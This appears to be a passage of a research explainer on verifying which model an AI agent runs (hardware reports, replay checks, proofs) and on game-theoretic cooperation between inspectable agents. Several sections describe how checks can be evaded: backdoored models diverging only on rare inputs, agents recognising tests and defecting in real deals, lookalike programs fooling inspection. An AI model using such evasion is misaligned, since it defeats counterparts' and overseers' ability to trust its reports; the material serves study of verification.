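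In return, the checker has to trust the chip's manufacturer, the protected software and whoever has physical control of the machine. The last is the main difficulty when an agent has to prove what it is running, because the machine's owner may be the person with a motive to cheat. This is less of a problem in the technology's usual use, where companies protect their data from a cloud provider that has a reputation to lose and little reason to attack its own servers.

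Since 2025, several academic teams have shown that someone with physical access to a server can defeat these protections using inexpensive equipment. In some cases they recovered the keys that sign reports, which let anyone who has them produce a valid report for a program that isn't running. Manufacturers generally consider physical attacks outside the scope of these products, so a software update may not help.

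A report from a machine in the owner's building is therefore weak evidence when a lot of money is at stake. It is much better evidence when the machine belongs to a cloud company with no interest in the deal, because the owner would need that company's help to tamper with it. Harack thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models, but not for secrets that a major state would try hard to steal.

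### Running the model again

The checker can also rerun the agent on the same input and compare the results. This needs no special hardware and no conversion to whole numbers, but whoever reruns the agent needs the weights, the prompt and everything else in the commitment. If the owner won't disclose these to the checker, a referee both sides trust can do the rerun.

An honest owner could fail a test that required an exact match, because differences in rounding can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model chooses, and the rest of the reply may then be completely different. The referee therefore feeds the owner's reply into the model, rather than generating a new one, and checks whether the model could have chosen each token. Rounding could explain a choice of "accept" if it scores 7.30 and "agree" scores 7.31, but not if "accept" scores 4 and "agree" scores 9.

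*DiFR* (2025) treats this as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the owner followed the agreed specification and that any differences come from harmless numerical noise. The alternative is that the owner changed something, such as the weights, precision or sampling settings. The specification includes the random seed so that the referee can reproduce random choices, because without the seed almost any plausible word could be the result of chance.

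Comparing the model's internal activations gives more information than comparing words. In *TOPLOC* (Ong et al.), the owner stores a compact fingerprint of the activations while generating the reply, and the referee checks whether its own activations are close enough. The fingerprint takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the raw activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The method made no errors in its developers' tests, including on different types of GPU, and checking a reply was much faster than generating it.

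*DiFR* describes a similar fingerprint. It can detect from only two output tokens whether an owner has compressed a model's weights to 4 bits, according to the summary listed by MATS, a research training programme. The summary reports an AUC above 0.999, meaning that a compressed model scored as more suspicious than an uncompressed one in over 99.9 per cent of random pairings.

These are good results against owners who substitute a cheaper model to save money. An owner who wants to cheat the checker may instead change the model as little as possible, and any tolerance for rounding leaves some room for such changes. A model with a backdoor can also behave exactly like the committed one except on rare inputs, and replay catches it only if the referee happens to select one of those inputs.

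### How many replies to check

A referee can check a sample instead of rerunning everything. If a substituted model has a 0.8 probability of passing each check, and the checks are independent, it passes all 20 checks with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2 per cent.

The result depends on how often the owner cheats. If the owner uses the substitute for only one message in a hundred, a randomly chosen message fails with probability 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. The owner then passes all 20 checks with probability 0.998²⁰, or 96 per cent. An owner who cheats only on the deal that matters will probably go undetected unless the referee checks that deal.

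More checks also mean more false alarms. If an honest model fails 1 per cent of checks because of rounding, it has an 18 per cent chance of failing at least one of 20. The referee can cut the false-alarm rate to 1.7 per cent by objecting only after two failures, but the full-time substitute then goes undetected 6.9 per cent of the time instead of 1.2 per cent.

Zhou shows that if a system passes n random checks without a failure, one can say with confidence 1 − α that it fails on at most a fraction 1 − α^(1/n) of requests. At 95 per cent confidence (α = 0.05), 20 clean checks show that the failure rate is at most 14 per cent, and it takes about 300 to show that it is at most 1 per cent. Zhou also tested nine models from seven providers and found that how consistently they reproduced their own outputs varied by a factor of 5.8, so the same number of checks gives weaker evidence with some providers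 than with others.

The owner must commit to the messages and settings before learning which ones the referee will check. Even then, the result often arrives after the deal has closed, so replay is most useful when the owner can still lose something, such as a deposit or future business.

### Comparing the three

| | Cryptographic proof | Signed hardware report | Rerunning samples |
|---|---|---|---|
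| Extra computing cost | 70–95 times ordinary use (FlashProve), 41–50 times (Sable) | Under 7% for most queries on an H100 | Less than one extra run for each reply checked |
| What stays secret | FlashProve hides the weights but not the prompt | Weights and prompt | Nothing from the referee |
| What the checker must trust | The cryptography and the checking software | The manufacturer, the measured code and whoever holds the machine | The referee, and a well-chosen tolerance |
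| Largest model demonstrated | 400 billion parameters | 70 billion in Zhu and colleagues' tests, with no limit in principle | 10 billion in TOPLOC's tests, with no limit in principle |

For most dealings between agents today, a hardware report from a neutral cloud company seems most practical. It takes little extra computation, works with ordinary models and protects the prompt. A proof is worth the added computation when the two sides can't agree on such a company and the messages are short. Replay suits open models, because anyone can rerun them to settle a dispute.

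### What knowing the model doesn't settle

All three methods establish only which model is running. That model could still have been trained to cheat, which is what audits and verifiers that inspect networks are meant to detect. The agent in the earlier example was 80 per cent sure of each of five independent claims. Becoming certain which program is running raises the chance that all five hold only from about 33 to 41 per cent. That is enough for the disk-space game with a loss of 1, but far below the 83 per cent needed with a loss of 10.

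None of the methods can rule out a second system that the checker never sees, either. The owner could run the committed agent in a hundred separate sessions with different instructions and send only the most favourable reply. That reply would pass every test unless the instructions were fixed in advance. A different model could also read the messages and decide when to replace the agent or ignore what the agent has agreed to. Lim and Yong similarly note that a proof that the committed model yields a certain output is not evidence that the owner's original, floating-point run ever took place.

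*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* considers a rule requiring developers to register every version of their models, and the software around them, with an independent body. This would make it harder to deny later that a registered system existed. But a developer could avoid detection by leaving a system off the register, unless somebody could also account for all the developer's computers.

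Agents that delegate work have the same problem on a smaller scale. If a procurement agent asks another agent to find prices, verifying the procurement agent doesn't verify the other one. Zhou shows that if one agent in the middle of a chain of delegation can't be verified, nothing that depends on its output can be verified either.

Finally, the owner can replace the model as soon as the check ends. The checker can ask for new evidence with each message, which is easy with hardware reports but slow with proofs. This protects the checker during the conversation, but it doesn't secure a promise about next month, because by then the owner may be running a different agent and have no reason to prove anything.

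## How much transparency does cooperation need?

Audits miss hidden behaviour, and a rounding difference can make an honest owner look guilty when a model is rerun. Two agents can still cooperate using imperfect checks if the checks catch enough cheats and accuse few enough honest agents. How good the checks must be depends on the payoffs and on what each agent learns about the other.

### The detection threshold

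Suppose two agents play the disk-space game. Each runs a check on the other's program and cooperates unless the check flags it. The check flags a program that always defects with probability q (the detection rate) and an honest program with probability f (the false-alarm rate). The two checks err independently.

Cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its counterpart 3. When two honest agents meet, each cooperates with probability 1 − f, so each expects 3(1 − f) − (1 − f) = 2(1 − f). An owner who submits a program that always defects pays nothing and collects 3 whenever the check misses it, which averages 3(1 − q). Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

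2(1 − f) ≥ 3(1 − q), or equivalently q ≥ (1 + 2f)/3.

With no false alarms, the check has to catch one cheat in three. With a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, it has to catch 40 per cent of cheats, because honest agents earn only 1.8. A check that flags honest agents and cheats equally often meets the condition only if it flags everyone.

The threshold rises with the temptation to defect. If a player gets T for defecting against a cooperator, the other payoffs stay the same and there are no false alarms, the condition becomes q ≥ 1 − 2/T. The check must catch half of all cheats when T is 4, 80 per cent when T is 10 and 90 per cent when T is 20.

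A larger loss from being cheated raises the threshold only if there are false alarms. If the loss rises from 1 to 10, cheating is no more attractive than before, so without false alarms the threshold stays at one third. But with a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, in 9 per cent of games between honest agents, a given agent cooperates while its counterpart wrongly flags it and defects, and the agent loses 10. Honest agents then earn only 0.99 on average, and the threshold rises to 67 per cent. The agents can avoid this mismatch if both see both results and both defect when either check raises a flag, which lowers the threshold to 40 per cent.

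Whether detection deters dishonesty is a separate question from whether an agent should trust a particular counterpart. When the loss is 10, an agent should cooperate only if it is more than five sixths sure that its counterpart is honest, however strong the deterrent. A detection rate of one third deters only owners who know the rate and care about the payoff.

The best tools in AuditBench found the hidden behaviour 58 per cent of the time. If they did as well against real cheats, that would be enough for cooperation in the disk-space game as long as the false-alarm rate was no higher than 37 per cent, but AuditBench didn't measure false alarms. The average on the hardest models was 22 per cent, which would not be enough even with no false alarms. The lower figure is the safer guide, because an owner who means to cheat will choose the disguise the check is least likely to catch.

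An agent can also cheat by being too suspicious. Suppose both agents' checks should have a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, but one owner secretly makes its agent's check stricter, so that it flags half of all honest counterparts. That owner saves the cost of cooperating in those games and earns 2.7 − 0.5 = 2.2, compared with 1.8 for following the rules. The counterpart therefore has to inspect how the agent carries out its checks as well as whether it intends to cooperate.

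### A belief instead of a program

An agent usually learns more from a real inspection than pass or fail. It may conclude that its counterpart is probably one kind of program and possibly another. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a belief about its counterpart, which assigns a probability to every program on a fixed list. A rule called the transparency map determines which belief each submitted program produces. Under full transparency, the belief puts all its probability on the right program. If every program produces the same belief, the players learn nothing and play the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

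When a program in this model is unsure, it works out which programs on the list it would cooperate with and adds up their probabilities. If the total reaches a set level, called its caution, it cooperates.

DupocBot cooperates only if it can prove that its counterpart will. Suppose a version of it is instead told that its counterpart is a copy of itself with 60 per cent probability and a program that always defects with 40 per cent probability. This version cooperates if its caution is set to 0.5 and defects if it is set to 0.8. At 0.5, it loses 1 if the counterpart turns out to be the defector, so it no longer has DupocBot's guarantee against exploitation.

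### Undetectable deviations

More information doesn't always help. An agent might learn which company wrote its counterpart, and the code's language and length, and still not know whether the counterpart will defect.

Duclaux and colleagues make this precise. A player has undetectable deviations if, whatever program they submit and whatever belief it receives, they could replace it with another program that looks the same to the counterpart and takes any action they choose. If both players can do this, transparency makes no difference to the outcomes they can sustain without randomizing over programs. For mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the argument is short:

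1. Suppose that two programs form an equilibrium in which both cooperate.
2. Player 1 replaces its program with a lookalike that defects.
3. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still cooperates.
4. Player 1 now gets 3 instead of 2, so the original pair was not an equilibrium.

The same reasoning rules out every outcome in which a player could gain by changing only their own action. That leaves the Nash equilibria of the original game, which are never ruled out because players can submit programs that ignore their beliefs. In the disk-space game, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection.

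One opaque player is enough to prevent cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues also prove that, in any such equilibrium, a player whose deviations can't be detected must play a best reply to the other player's action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply is always to defect. The other player would then get −1 by cooperating and can guarantee at least 0 by always defecting, so both defect. An agent therefore gains nothing by letting itself be inspected if the other player stays opaque.

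An owner doesn't have to reveal an agent's exact program. Cooperation only requires that every program consistent with what the inspection shows would cooperate. If an inspection leaves a thousand candidates and all of them would cooperate, it doesn't matter which one is running.

Black-box testing fails this condition when an agent can recognise the tests, because a lookalike can pass them all, however many there are, and still defect in the real negotiation.

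Tests become useful when the agent sometimes mistakes one for the real negotiation. Suppose an agent always defects in the real game and has a 1 per cent chance, in each test, of mistaking it for the real game and defecting. After n independent tests, the detection rate is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which reaches the one-third threshold for the disk-space game after 41 tests. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, it takes 406 tests.

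The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give an owner the same kind of deviation against a black-box inspector with limited computing power.

### How much information was enough in one experiment

Duclaux and colleagues measured how much transparency their library of eight programs needed for cooperation. If all eight programs are equally likely, an agent starts with 3 bits of uncertainty about which one its counterpart is. The transparency level is the fraction of this uncertainty that a signal removes on average, from 0 for no information to 1 for certainty. They varied the transparency level in steps of 0.01 and tried nine caution levels.

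They used two kinds of signal. Under behavioural signals, two programs count as similar if they take the same actions against the eight programs in the library. Under syntactic signals, they count as similar if few edits turn one program's code into the other's. In both cases, the belief gives more probability to programs that resemble the actual counterpart. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium, for caution levels of 0.5 and above.

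| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change is abrupt when caution is 0.8 and signals are behavioural. At transparency 0.47, every equilibrium is mutual defection, but at 0.48 full cooperation is an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. Transparency of 0.48 removes about 1.4 of the 3 bits of uncertainty, which is like narrowing eight equally likely programs to three.

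Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency with behavioural signals. There, they cycled among several programs and cooperated about a fifth of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency.

A caution of 1 requires full transparency because anything less leaves some probability on the program that always defects, and an agent that insists on certainty will not accept even a small chance of meeting it. The kind of signal matters as well as the amount of information. At the same transparency level of 0.5, agents with a caution of 0.8 can cooperate if the signals are behavioural but not if they are syntactic.

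These numbers don't carry over to real agents. They come from a toy library of eight short programs and assume that DupocBot fails to find any unresolved proof within its budget. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher caution levels, cooperation also appears at some low levels of transparency, disappears, and then returns as transparency increases. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency always helps in general.

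The thresholds also depend heavily on the rule that the programs follow. The signals are defined so that the actual counterpart gets the highest probability whenever transparency is above 0, so a program that acted on the likeliest candidate would identify its counterpart every time. The experiment therefore measures how much evidence one kind of cautious program needs, which may be much more than cooperation requires.

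### Cooperating with similar agents

To cooperate, an agent may not need to know its counterpart's program if it knows how similar the two are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies agents that see only a single, possibly noisy number measuring how differently their two policies make the decision at hand. A trusted mediator could supply it, or the agents might infer it from something like a shared code base.

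One of their examples uses the disk-space game with 1 added to every payoff, which doesn't affect the players' incentives. Each owner chooses a threshold for their agent, which cooperates if the difference it sees is no greater than that threshold. The difference is the gap between the two owners' thresholds plus random noise, drawn separately for each agent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

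If both owners choose a threshold of 1, there is no gap, the difference never exceeds 1, and both agents always cooperate. Suppose that player 1 now lowers its threshold to 0.9 in order to defect sometimes:

1. The gap is 0.1, so each agent sees 0.1 plus noise.
2. Player 1's agent cooperates if the noise is at most 0.8, so it defects 20 per cent of the time and saves 0.2.
3. Player 2's agent cooperates if the noise is at most 0.9, so it defects 10 per cent of the time, which costs player 1 0.3.
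4. Player 1 ends up with 1.9 instead of 2.

Raising the threshold doesn't help either, because player 1's agent already always cooperates and the gap would only make player 2's agent defect more. A threshold of 1 for both is therefore an equilibrium, even though neither agent sees the other's program.

The example works because cooperating gives the other player three times what the cooperator gives up. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, with this kind of noise, the ratio has to be at least two. If the ratio is exactly two and the noise instead follows a bell curve, the agents can cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium.

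In principle, one bit of information can be enough. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the right measure of difference between two players' policies can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than their minimax payoff, the least that the other player can hold them to. Their measure outputs 0 if both players have submitted the agreed policies and 1 otherwise. This covers essentially the same outcomes as full transparency, but whoever computes the measure must still examine both policies thoroughly in place of the agents.

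Full transparency allows equilibria in which one player earns far more than the other, so players may disagree about which equilibrium to play. A more natural measure leaves less room for disagreement. Oesterheld and colleagues show that in symmetric games of this type, under certain conditions on the measure, players must earn equal payoffs in any equilibrium unless another equilibrium is better for both of them. The main conditions are that the measure treats the players alike, that no policy looks more similar to a given policy than an exact copy does, and that large differences reveal little. If one player earned less, that player could gain by copying the other's policy.

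Neural networks can learn to cooperate in this way, but they need preparatory training. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of networks on a more complex Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets −1 for full cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. The networks took turns improving their responses to each other. All 26 runs without preparatory training ended at or near mutual defection. In another 28 runs, each network first learned to do well both against copies of itself and against random networks. Twenty-six of these runs ended in partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was about −2.77, a little over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation.

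The networks cooperated almost fully after the preparation, then cooperated less when they trained against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that learning to recognise random opponents may not prepare a network for opponents that have trained to exploit it.

For language-model agents, the hard part is finding a measure that reflects how they will make the decision. A measure that compared only their weights would miss differences in their prompts, so an owner could change an agent's prompt to make it defect instead of cooperate without changing the measured value.

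### Decisions that may leak

Other agents may learn what an agent has decided even when they cannot see its program. *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) describes two firms that must each decide whether to sue the other. A firm gains a small reward r by suing and loses a larger amount p if it is sued. Each firm first discusses its decision with its board, and the decision leaks with probability ε. If a firm believes that the other would respond to a leaked plan to sue by suing as well, it does better by cooperating (not suing) whenever pε > r.

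With p = 3 and r = 1, this is the disk-space game with 2 subtracted from every payoff. The leak probability must exceed one third, the same as the detection threshold without false alarms, because in both cases a cheat saves 1 for certain and risks losing 3. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries may therefore benefit from spying on each other.

The calculation assumes that the other firm will cooperate if it doesn't detect a planned defection. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) drops that assumption. Let α be the chance that the counterpart notices a planned defection, and β the chance that it would otherwise cooperate. In the disk-space game, an agent that planned to cooperate expects a payoff of 3β − 1 if it does so and 3(1 − α)β if it switches to defecting. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when αβ ≥ 1/3.

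An agent that is sure of its counterpart's goodwill therefore needs a one-in-three chance of being noticed. If it thinks its counterpart will cooperate with probability 0.5, it needs a two-in-three chance. If it puts that probability below one third, no amount of transparency is enough, because even an agent certain to be noticed would lose only cooperation it already doubts it will get.

Capraro and Halpern developed this condition to explain why people cooperate in one-off laboratory games. It fits the finding that people cooperate more when the benefit is larger or the cost is smaller. They suggest that people expect others to detect their intentions, as often happens in everyday life, and carry that expectation into anonymous experiments where it doesn't apply. A counterpart would need some other way to detect an AI agent's intentions, such as access to its plans or logs.

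This cooperation depends on beliefs that may be wrong. An agent that learned its plans never leak would have a reason to defect. Halpern and Pass also show that translucency rules out few strategies. If players may believe anything about how others would react to a change of plan, rational players can rule out a strategy only if its best possible payoff is below the worst payoff of some alternative. In the disk-space game, the best payoff from cooperating is 2 and the worst from defecting is 0, so both remain reasonable. *Translucent Players* (2016), a later version of the paper by Capraro and Halpern, notes that a full equilibrium theory would need strong assumptions about what players believe of each other.

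### Paying to simulate a counterpart

Instead of waiting for a leak, an agent might pay to find out what its counterpart will do. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) defines a game in which player 1 can pay a cost c to learn player 2's action before choosing its own. The paper assumes that player 1 then chooses the action that gives it the highest payoff, and acknowledges that this assumption limits where the results apply.

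Under this assumption, simulation is useless in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Player 1's best reply is to defect whatever it learns, so simulating would lower its payoff without changing its choice. The grounded FairBot avoids this problem because its code commits it to cooperating when it sees cooperation, even though defecting would give it a higher payoff.

Simulation can help when player 1 wants to cooperate with an honest counterpart. Suppose player 1 is a buyer who decides whether to pay in advance, and the other player is a seller who decides whether to deliver. If the buyer pays and the seller delivers, both get 2. If the seller takes the payment and doesn't deliver, the buyer loses 1 and the seller gets 3. If the buyer doesn't pay, both get 0. Without simulation, the seller would cheat any buyer who paid, so the buyer doesn't pay.

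If the buyer can simulate the seller at a cost c of 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the buyer simulates a third of the time and otherwise pays without simulating, while the seller cheats 10 per cent of the time. The seller averages 2 whether it cheats or not, since cheating succeeds only two times in three. The buyer averages 1.7 whether it simulates or not. Some cheating has to remain, because a buyer facing an honest seller would stop simulating, and the seller could then cheat freely. The seller's probability of cheating in this equilibrium equals c, so cheaper simulation makes cheating rarer.

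Simulation can also leave both players worse off. Suppose player 2 can either hide a coin in one hand for player 1 to find or refuse to play, in which case both get 0. If player 1 guesses correctly, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 loses 1. If player 1 guesses wrong, player 1 loses 1 and player 2 gets 3. Without simulation, player 2 picks a hand at random and each player gets 1 on average. If player 1 can use simulation to predict which hand player 2 will choose, player 2 would lose 1 by playing, so player 2 refuses and both get 0.

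If player 1 can give up 0.1 of its payoff to simulate player 2 and find out where the coin is, player 2 mostly stays away. In equilibrium, player 2 plays only 5 per cent of the time and player 1 simulates half the time. Player 2's average payoff is 0 and player 1's is 0.05. Player 1 would be better off if it could prove that it was unable to simulate. The same could happen to a negotiating agent that can find out its counterpart's limits too easily, since counterparts with something to hide may refuse to deal with it.

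### Where the models agree and differ

| Model | What an agent learns | When mutual cooperation is possible in the disk-space game |
|---|---|---|
| Imperfect check | Whether a check flags its counterpart | The detection rate is at least (1 + 2f)/3 |
| Duclaux and colleagues | A belief about which program it faces | Transparency is at least 0.07 to 1, depending on caution and the type of signal |
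| Oesterheld and colleagues | One number for how different the two policies are | Becoming less cooperative makes an agent look different enough |
| Halpern and Pass | Its counterpart's decision, if it leaks | The chance of a leak is above one third |
| Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer | Its counterpart's action, at a cost | Never, if the simulating player always takes the best-paying action |

In all of these models, information supports cooperation only if a plan to cheat changes what the counterpart sees and the counterpart responds to that change. The amount of information required is often modest. In two of the models, a one-third chance of being caught is enough because a player who cooperates gives up a third of what the other player gains. Mutual defection remains possible in every model.

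Experiments differ on whether agents come to cooperate. In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments, populations reliably came to cooperate once transparency was high enough, but they started with programs such as DupocBot already available. In Oesterheld and colleagues' experiments, neural networks had to learn how to use the signal, and they defected without preparation.

The models also differ in why an agent returns its counterpart's cooperation. Punishing defection takes no commitment in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since defecting always gives the higher payoff. Rewarding cooperation is harder, because an agent that knows its counterpart will cooperate still gains 1 by defecting. A submitted program solves this by fixing the response in advance. In Halpern and Pass's model, each player cooperates for fear that its own defection will leak. A player that simulates its counterpart and remains free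 to choose has the most accurate information but neither of these reasons to cooperate.

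## Can watching behaviour replace seeing the policy?

Agents that deal with each other repeatedly can cooperate without reading any code, because each can watch what the other does and stop cooperating if the other cheats. This avoids much of the verification problem. A buyer that can see whether the goods arrived doesn't need to know which program the seller's agent was running, or whether that program's output determined what the seller did. The buyer relies instead on the seller expecting to lose more later than it would gain by cheating now.

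### How long the relationship has to last

Suppose two agents play the disk-space game repeatedly. Each cooperates until it detects a defection, then defects in every later round. An agent detects each defection with probability d and never raises a false alarm. The discount factor, δ, is the weight an agent gives the next round's payoff relative to this round's. It can also stand for the probability that there will be a next round.

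An agent that always cooperates gets 2 per round, which is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ) in total. Let V be the total for an agent that always defects. It gets 3 now. With probability 1 − d its counterpart notices nothing, so the agent starts the next round in the same position. With probability d it gets 0 from then on. Therefore

V = 3 + δ(1 − d)V, or V = 3/(1 − δ(1 − d)).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if

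2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3/(1 − δ(1 − d)), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/(1 + 2d).

The same condition applies to an agent considering a single defection. If δ is the chance of another round, the last column of the table gives the average length of a relationship that just meets the condition.

| Chance of detecting each defection (d) | Lowest discount factor | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
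| 0.5 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 51 |

In a one-off game, a check has to catch at least a third of cheats before the agents act, but a 1 per cent chance of noticing each defection can be enough to sustain cooperation in a long relationship.

The calculation assumes that neither agent knows which round is the last. If both know, neither has a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Permanent punishment also works badly when agents can mistake cooperation for defection. If such a false alarm occurs in 1 per cent of rounds, two honest agents cooperate for only about 100 rounds on average before they start defecting for good. Practical rules therefore need to let agents return to cooperation after an apparent defection.

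### Judging a counterpart by one's own rewards

Defection is easy to recognise in the disk-space game, where each player has only two actions. In most real dealings, cooperation is a long series of actions, and an agent may see only some of them. Clifton's agenda lists four learning methods for such settings, and the methods differ in how much the agents must see. They date from 2017 and 2018 and use small neural networks in simple games, so their results are mostly of historical interest. The results still show how much each kind of observation helps.

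In three of the four methods, the agent trains in a copy of the game before it meets its counterpart. It learns a cooperative policy, trained to maximise the combined reward, and a defecting policy, trained to maximise the agent's own reward. During the real game, it switches between them or mixes them. These methods don't require the counterpart's code, but Clifton notes that they do require its reward function, which defines the counterpart's goals. The counterpart's owner may be as unwilling to disclose the reward function as the code.

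Consequentialist conditional cooperation requires the least observation (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017, *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*). The agent observes only its own rewards and the part of the game it can see. It estimates its average reward when both players cooperate and when it cooperates with a defector, then sets a threshold between the two. It cooperates while its actual average is above the threshold and defects while it is below.

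Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this in a game called Fishery, in which two agents fish from opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Young fish are worth 1 point and swim across the lake, where they mature and are worth 3. Cooperating means leaving the young fish for the other agent. The threshold agents kept cooperating with cooperators and quickly stopped defectors from exploiting them fully. Peysakhovich and Lerer also prove that, in the long run, a counterpart that always cooperates earns the full cooperative payoff, while one that keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold earns no more than it would under mutual defection. The proof covers games in which any two policies settle into a steady average reward.

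An agent that relies on its long-run average payoff may respond to defection too late, because a longer record of cooperation lets the counterpart defect more times before the average falls below the agent's threshold. In the disk-space game the two averages are 2 and −1, so a threshold 5 per cent of the way from 2 to −1 is 1.85. After 100 rounds of mutual cooperation, a counterpart could defect six times before the agent responded. After 1,000 rounds, it could defect 53 times.

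### Watching the state and the actions

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, use more information. Their agent sees the full state of the game, such as where both players and all the fruit are, but not the counterpart's actions or rewards. It works in four steps:

1. The agent mixes its cooperative and defecting policies in different proportions to get a range of policies from fully defecting to fully cooperative.
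2. A neural network learns to estimate a player's degree of cooperation from a sequence of game states.
3. During the game, the agent applies this network to recent states and smooths the estimates over time.
4. The agent plays a policy slightly more cooperative than the one it has detected.

The small extra generosity in step 4 lets two such agents escape mutual defection without losing much to a real defector. Pairs of these agents reached full cooperation in both test games, even when both started by defecting. Against an opponent that alternated between cooperation and defection, the agent earned more than an unconditional cooperator, and the two players together earned more than if the agent had always defected. But detection was less accurate when the opponent switched quickly, because the opponent might change again before the agent had recognised the previous change. The network had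 also learned only from policies the researchers trained, so it might miss an unfamiliar way of cheating.

*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduces approximate Markov tit-for-tat, in which the agent also sees each action its counterpart takes. When the counterpart does something that the agent's cooperative policy wouldn't have done, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times, with and without that action, to estimate how much the counterpart gained by it. The agent adds this gain to a running total. When the total passes a limit, the agent defects for just long enough that the counterpart loses more than it gained, then goes back to cooperating. In the disk-space game, the counterpart gains 1 by defecting and loses 2 in each round of punishment, so a single round can be enough.

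Measuring a partner's gains works much better than matching its actions. Lerer and Peysakhovich compared their tit-for-tat method, which measures gains, with a rule of defecting forever after any unexpected action. In their version of the Coin Game, two tit-for-tat agents averaged 63 points each, close to the 68 of two unconditional cooperators. Two agents using the unforgiving rule averaged 2, the same as two constant defectors, because separately trained agents cooperate in slightly different ways and every difference counts as cheating under that rule.

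Peysakhovich and Lerer later compared the two switching methods in a version of Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2. In a "risky" variant, the other player instead has a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 points, so the average loss is the same. The table shows how much more each strategy lost against a constant defector than it would have by defecting too, and how much more an opponent gained by cooperating with it than by defecting.

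| Strategy | Loss to a defector, ordinary | Loss to a defector, risky | Opponent's gain from cooperating, ordinary | Opponent's gain from cooperating, risky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 18.4 | 23.6 | −12.3 | −12.8 |
| Reward threshold | 4.6 | 12.2 | 3.3 | −5.7 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.5 |

When losses were frequent and small, watching rewards worked about as well as watching actions and took far less computation. When losses were rare and large, opponents did better by defecting against the threshold agent than by cooperating with it. An agent that judges only by results may also punish bad luck. In Peysakhovich and Lerer's example, someone divides money by rolling one of two dice, one of which usually gives an even split. If they choose that die and it happens to give an uneven split, the agent treats them as a defector.

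### Shaping how the counterpart learns

A learning agent can also influence what its counterpart learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. The best-known early method is LOLA, introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017). It requires the most access of the four, because each agent needs the numerical parameters of the other's policy.

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the two agents' parameters and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁ as if θ₂ were fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that its counterpart is about to take a learning step of its own, and takes into account how its own policy affects that step. With step sizes a and b, its update is

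Δθ₁ = a · ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + ab · (∂V₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the ordinary learner's update. In the second term, ∂V₁/∂θ₂ is how much agent 1 gains from a change in agent 2's policy, and ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂ is how much agent 1 can change the direction in which agent 2 learns.

Foerster and colleagues tried this in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that gives each player −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Over 50 runs, pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06, mostly by learning tit-for-tat. LOLA also gave an agent an advantage over an ordinary learner: when the two were paired, the LOLA agent scored −1.28 and the ordinary learner −1.54.

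Foerster and colleagues also tested a version in which the agent has no access to its counterpart's parameters. It records what the counterpart does in each situation, finds the parameters that make those actions most likely, and uses them in place of the true ones. In the Coin Game, ordinary learners picked up coins of either colour indiscriminately. LOLA agents picked up their own colour about 80 per cent of the time with the true parameters and about 60 per cent with estimated ones. If indiscriminate collection means about 50 per cent, estimating the parameters from behaviour gave roughly a third of the improvement that seeing them did.

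One reason for the gap is that networks with different parameters can behave identically. Rearranging the units in a layer, for example, changes a network's parameters but not its behaviour. This makes the estimates noisy, as well as the updates that depend on them.

### Learning about a counterpart during play

Methods that followed LOLA either still modelled the counterpart's learning step, which requires knowing its learning rule, or trained a slow-learning agent to influence fast-learning ones. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) needed neither approach in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents are sequence models, which, like language models, predict what comes next from everything so far. Such a model can adapt to a counterpart within a single game without any change to its weights.

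The agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They played half of their training games against another learning agent and half against a simple program with five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents weren't told which kind of opponent they faced. Across ten runs, with either of two learning algorithms, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

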